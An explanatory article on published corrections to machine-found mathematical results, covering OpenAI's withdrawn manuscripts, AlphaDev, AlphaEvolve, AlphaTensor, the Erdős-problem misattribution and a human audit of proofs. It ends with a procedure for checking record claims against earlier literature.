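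At the end, one of the people who wrote the original proof read the main theorem and its corrections, and the team traced the definitions back to Lean's basic ones. The theorem and its definitions are also in a single challenge file, so other readers can make the same checks without going through the library.

Putting numbers into the final statement reveals one more scope condition. The error is

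ν = 100,000 · k²m⁴ · (ε^(1/40,000) + (d/q)^(1/40,000) + e^(−k/(2,560,000m²))),

where ε is the probability of failing the test and q is the size of the field. The theorem is only informative if ν is below 1. Even for a single variable, the last term then requires k to be at least about 125 million, and the first requires ε to be smaller than about 10^(−848,000). A later Lean proof by the same team improves the exponent from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192.

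## What published corrections have changed, and how to check a correction

The formal proof by Lu and colleagues corrected two conditions in a published theorem and left the rest unchanged. Other corrections to machine-found results show that a result is false, as with Sakana AI's kernel speeds, or that it holds in fewer cases than people thought. Some concern the baseline, the earlier work that a new result has to beat, and others concern credit. A programmer who wants to use an algorithm can ignore a dispute over credit but needs to know about a sign error.

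### The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including the proof that ω is at most 9/4. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. One of the three was the algebraic geometry manuscript *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*. Weil classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, which predicts that certain topological features of a space defined by polynomials come from smaller spaces of the same kind.

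Some sign errors are misprints, but others invalidate the justification for a step. Over the real numbers, for example, x² + y² = 0 forces both x and y to be zero. If the correct equation is x² − y² = 0, then x = y = 1 is also a solution, and an argument that needed both numbers to be zero fails.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to an outdated citation. This one batch of revisions therefore affected correctness, scope and credit. A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny, fixes errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix.

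The first corrections left the other 719 manuscripts in place, but OpenAI had not presented them all as equally reliable. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the problems have a complete Lean proof. Such a proof can't contain a sign error that breaks the argument, but the other 58 percent had not been checked this way. The release also classed only 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, so "372 solved problems" would have been wrong even without the withdrawals.

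The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release. That counts only the mistakes people found in the first few days, and the real share of manuscripts with mistakes is probably much higher. Liu, whose group helped develop a checking tool called OSVerify, reports that the tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven were not a random sample, but they show that a correct conclusion can come with a faulty proof, and that OpenAI's internal review missed these mistakes.

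### The condition behind AlphaDev's sorting shortcut

In June 2023 Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues presented AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds short programs one machine instruction at a time. According to their paper, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, its small sorting routines "outperformed previously known human benchmarks". The routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the benchmark.

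The saving comes from a shortcut. An ordinary routine for three numbers A, B and C first compares B with C and exchanges them if they are in the wrong order. It then does the same for A and C, and finally for the first two positions. The last two comparisons produce these outputs:

```
smallest = min(A, B, C)
middle   = max(min(A, C), B)
largest  = max(A, C)
```

After the first comparison, B is no larger than C, so the smallest of the three numbers is A or B. AlphaDev's version therefore calculates min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), which saves an instruction.

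If a programmer copies only the last two steps and leaves out the first comparison, the shortcut can corrupt the data. For A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, it gives min(2, 3) = 2, max(min(2, 1), 3) = 3 and max(2, 1) = 2. The output is 2, 3, 2, which loses the 1 and duplicates the 2. The C++ library libc++ adopted the shortcut, and the documentation beside the function that uses it states that the second and third values must already be in order.

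Cassio Neri's July 2023 correction concerned the baseline. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gives a routine for sorting three numbers that is both shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's routine still sorts correctly, and it is still shorter than the benchmark DeepMind chose. But it was soon surpassed, and comparing instruction counts against one benchmark could not have shown how much improvement was still possible.

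### AlphaEvolve and "the first improvement, after 56 years"

For the 48-product algorithm, the disputed word is "first". In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues described it as "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The setting was the multiplication of 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, where Strassen's method takes 49 products. Five earlier methods take fewer:

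| Earlier method | Products | Works for complex numbers | Works on matrix blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Yes | No |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Yes | No |
| Rosowski, 2019 | 46 | Yes | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | No | Yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Yes | Yes |

The paper's footnote excludes the first three because they don't work recursively. That is fair for anyone interested in large matrices, but not for someone multiplying single 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which could already be done with 48 multiplications in 1968. AlphaTensor's method doesn't apply to complex matrices because it is valid only where 1 + 1 = 0.

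Kaporin's algorithm meets both conditions, is exact, and uses the same number of products, so the word "first" is wrong under any reading of "in this setting". If Kaporin's was the first improvement, Strassen's count stood for 55 years instead of 56.

Much of the original result still holds. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is correct and uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's. The test by Moran and colleagues showed that it is also a different algorithm from Kaporin's. The rational version by Dumas and colleagues widened the scope of the original announcement from complex numbers to every ring that contains 1/2. Corrections usually take something away from a result, so a reader who looks only for retractions could miss one that adds to it.

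### AlphaTensor's 5×5 record

On 5 October 2022, Fawzi and colleagues announced that AlphaTensor had found an algorithm for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 products, two fewer than the previous best. Less than a week later, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published one with 95. They started from AlphaTensor's algorithm and rewrote it step by step until one product became unnecessary.

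Their rewriting uses flips. Suppose that two products share the factor a. The first multiplies a by b and contributes to the output with coefficients c, and the second multiplies a by b′ and contributes with coefficients c′. The total doesn't change under this replacement:

```
before:   a·b  with c          and   a·b′ with c′
after:    a·(b + b′)  with c   and   a·b′ with c′ − c
```

The extra a·b′ in the first product cancels the −c in the second. A flip doesn't save any multiplications by itself, but after many flips two products may share both factors. One multiplication can then replace them, with c + c′ as its coefficients.

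The 96-product algorithm remained correct and was useful as a starting point. The comparison with 98 products also remained correct for what people knew before October 2022. In 2025, *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* reduced the count to 93 over any field, not just in arithmetic modulo 2.

None of these algorithms is the best choice for large matrices. When a 5×5 algorithm with 96 products is applied recursively to n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power log₅ 96 ≈ 2.836. With 95 products the exponent is 2.829, and with 93 it is 2.816. Strassen's 1969 method has an exponent of 2.807, which a 5×5 algorithm could beat only with 91 products or fewer. The new algorithms can therefore count as improvements only over other 5×5 methods, not over all methods for multiplying large matrices.

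### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, he also claimed progress on eleven others and described the problems as "open for decades". Weil deleted the post after criticism from mathematicians and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

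The misunderstanding came from the word "open". On the website that collects these problems, "open" means only that Thomas Bloom, who runs it, doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Bloom said that GPT-5 had found published papers with solutions he hadn't known about. The solutions were real, and the references were useful because the site could now list them, but the credit belonged to the people who had written the papers.

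Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. According to Bloom, GPT-5 had returned references, and Weil's post presented them as new solutions. The distinction matters when deciding how to use the model, because a tool that finds forgotten papers is valuable even if it doesn't prove anything.

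A different version of the problem occurred in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro produced its own proof for Erdős problem 397, and Liu notes that this turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m) that count the ways to choose m things out of 2m. It asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers are equal to each other when all the m's are different. The answer is no, because for every a ≥ 2 and c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

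C(2a, a) · C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) · C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) · C(4a, 2a) · C(2c + 2, c + 1).

For a = 2, c is 49. The first two factors multiply to 6 · 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 · 70 = 1,400 on the right, so the left product is 3.96 times the right. The last factor on the right is 2 · 99/50 = 3.96 times the last factor on the left, so the two sides are equal. A few lines of algebra are enough to verify the formula, and a Lean proof would also confirm it, but neither would show that students had encountered the same question fourteen years earlier.

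### The citation dispute over OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. The announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted that day, described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

Experts who read the manuscript disagreed. Scientific American reports that they found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This dispute is about credit, but it also affects the baseline. If other people had made progress in the last few years, the new theorem is a smaller step from their work than from the state of the field a decade ago.

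Liu describes another complaint, that key ideas may have come from researchers' unpublished work. This is much harder to settle because readers can't compare the proof with a published paper and would need records of who shared the ideas and what the model had access to.

Neither complaint affects the theorems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as it stood on 4 August, also describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". Unlike "no progress", that description allows for recent progress by others. A similar dispute followed in September over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that two human researchers had been working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it.

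Willison pointed out that the August announcement gave a cost of less than $2,000 per result but also left out how many problems OpenAI had spent that much on without success. That number is available for the October release, in which the model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. If each attempt costs the same, a success costs about five times as much at 9 percent as at 45 percent.

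### The human audit of the ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the most systematic check of the August results. It assesses how much the reviews of the ten proofs, written by mathematicians and others, established, but it doesn't reconstruct the proofs themselves.

By 27 August the collection held 23 documents. Eighteen were assessments of individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, which has one chapter for each result, and five were about procedures and ethics. Every chapter had at least one assessment, but chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one. The project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, any help they had from AI, any conflicts of interest and what they were unsure of.

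The audit sorts problems into four categories. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader can supply without changing the theorem. "Verification incomplete" means that nobody checked deeply enough to tell whether there is an error. The last category is the most useful, because a reviewer who finds no error may not have looked at the difficult part.

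The audit ended with no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the largest volume of certain convex bodies, is the weakest point. One of its two reviewers recommended minor revision, and the other asked for major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Neither found a counterexample, but the chapter's verification remains incomplete.

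Other research has supported some chapters, though not always the full theorem. For chapter 4, a concurrent paper by S. Zhou also disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Zhou constructs one pair of different groups with the same algebra, whereas OpenAI claims an infinite family. If OpenAI's proof failed, Zhou's pair would still disprove the conjecture, but the claim of an infinite family would be unsupported.

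The support for chapter 7 is more direct. OpenAI proved that it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a given target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest possible. A paper by Song raises the factor to n^(1/8−ε), where ε is any small positive number. For n = 1,000,000, OpenAI's factor is about 1.035 and Song's is close to 5.6. Any method that got within OpenAI's factor would also get within Song's larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided that both use the same definitions and assumptions.

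The audit has limits, which Sienicki and Sienicki disclose. They contributed to the reviews they assessed, and they used generative AI in organising, writing and checking the article. They also warn against treating the 18 documents as the work of 18 independent reviewers.

### A reversed condition that came from a PDF

The audit's most instructive case is a correction that was itself wrong. An early review of chapter 6, by the same two authors, reported that a condition in OpenAI's proof was the wrong way round. In that chapter, players who share quantum entanglement play the same game n times at once, and the question is how fast their chance of winning every round falls as n grows.

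Arguments of this type typically build up a set D of rounds, one at a time. In the manuscript, the condition for continuing is that the following average is greater than some fixed number δ:

```
manuscript:      average chance of losing a round outside D,
                 given that the players won every round in D

extracted text:  average chance of winning a round outside D,
                 given that the players won every round in D
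```

If the average chance of losing is greater than δ, at least one round has a chance of losing greater than δ. Adding that round to D multiplies the probability of winning every round in D by less than 1 − δ. After k steps this probability is below (1 − δ)ᵏ, but it can't fall below the probability of winning all n rounds, so the process has to stop. For example, if the players win all n rounds with probability 0.01 and δ is 0.1, it takes at most 43 steps.

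The argument fails if "losing" is replaced with "winning". Players who always win satisfy the altered condition every time, but their probability stays at 1, so this argument puts no limit on the number of steps. The reviewers' objection was mathematically sound but applied to a misread formula. The manuscript writes losing round i as Wᵢ with a bar over it, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewers found this when they looked at the typeset page, and they withdrew the criticism in their revised review of 25 August.

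Before accepting a reported error, one should find the disputed line in the typeset version of the paper and check that the critic used the same edition. Bars, minus signs, primes and subscripts need special attention because text extraction easily loses them. A counterexample must satisfy every hypothesis of the theorem, including those stated several pages earlier.

If an error is genuine, a reader also needs to know what depends on it. In the October withdrawals, one sign error also led to the withdrawal of two other manuscripts that shared a construction with the first. The mistakes in the eleven preprints that OSVerify examined did not overturn the main conclusions. A reader can often tell how far an error reaches by listing every later step that uses the faulty line, then checking whether a weaker version of the line would be enough.

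OSVerify separates suspecting an error from confirming one. One agent splits a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and a second classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. Liu reports test results for 94 solutions to problems from First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026. The test used a deliberately weak language model and allowed at most 5 percent of the correct solutions to be rejected. OSVerify caught 58 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 36 percent for a majority vote of 16 separate judgments. Training the second agent raised OSVerify's rate to 62 percent. A clean report from this version would therefore have been weak evidence that a proof is correct, though stronger models should do better.

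OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers the company's attempts at all ten First Proof problems. Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI had considered one attempt likely to be correct but reassessed it after criticism from experts and others. They recommend leaving withdrawn objections in the public record, with the reasons for withdrawing them. Otherwise someone who finds an old copy of the chapter 6 review will report the same error again.

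### Searching the literature before comparing records

Whether a new algorithm sets a record depends on which earlier methods count. An earlier method invalidates a new claim if it works everywhere the new method is supposed to work and is at least as efficient by the same measure. The following procedure is for matrix multiplication, but most of it applies to other problems.

1. Write out the claim in full before searching. For AlphaEvolve's algorithm it would be: 4×4 matrices, complex numbers, works on blocks, exact, 48 products, not counting multiplication by fixed coefficients. "Faster than Strassen" leaves out most of this.

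2. Search for the mathematical object as well as the achievement. Kaporin's paper is called *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, so a search for "faster matrix multiplication" could easily miss it. Useful terms include "Brent equations", "tensor rank" and "bilinear complexity". For a problem like Erdős 397, search for the formula too, since a contest paper won't mention the problem's number.

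3. Match the number system. An earlier method counts only if it works over the numbers named in the claim. The 93-product algorithm for 5×5 matrices therefore displaces AlphaTensor's 96, but an algorithm valid only modulo 2 could not displace a record for real numbers.

4. Check whether the entries have to commute. A method that works on blocks also works on ordinary numbers, so it counts against both kinds of claim. Waksman's and Rosowski's methods count only against claims about single numbers.

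5. Separate exact methods from approximate ones. The approximate method for 4×4 matrices with 46 products doesn't displace an exact one with 48. An exact method does displace an approximate one that needs as many products or more.

6. Convert both costs to the same measure. A count of products can't be compared with a count of all operations, and neither gives a running time. For recursive use, compare the powers of n, which would have shown at once that 96 products for 5×5 blocks don't beat Strassen's method. For a sorting routine, state which instructions the count includes and time both versions on the same machine.

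7. Combine known methods before calling a new one the best. A special algorithm for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix, for example, is an improvement only with 95 products or fewer, because two runs of a 48-product algorithm already do it with 96. Tables of records don't always include every such combination.

8. Compare the dates on which the methods first became public, and keep the version of each paper that you used. A journal's publication date can be a year or more after the first preprint. If two groups reached the same count, check whether a change of basis connects their algorithms, because an independent discovery and a rediscovery deserve different descriptions.

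9. Ask someone who works on the problem, preferably the author of the closest earlier result. A database entry marked "open" or "best known" records what its maintainer has heard about. If the search still finds nothing better, publish the claim with its conditions and the date of the search, for example "the fewest products we found for exact multiplication of 4×4 complex matrices by a method that works on blocks, as of May 2025". Kaporin's paper would still contradict the word "fewest" if it used 47 products, but at 48 it would only require a citation.
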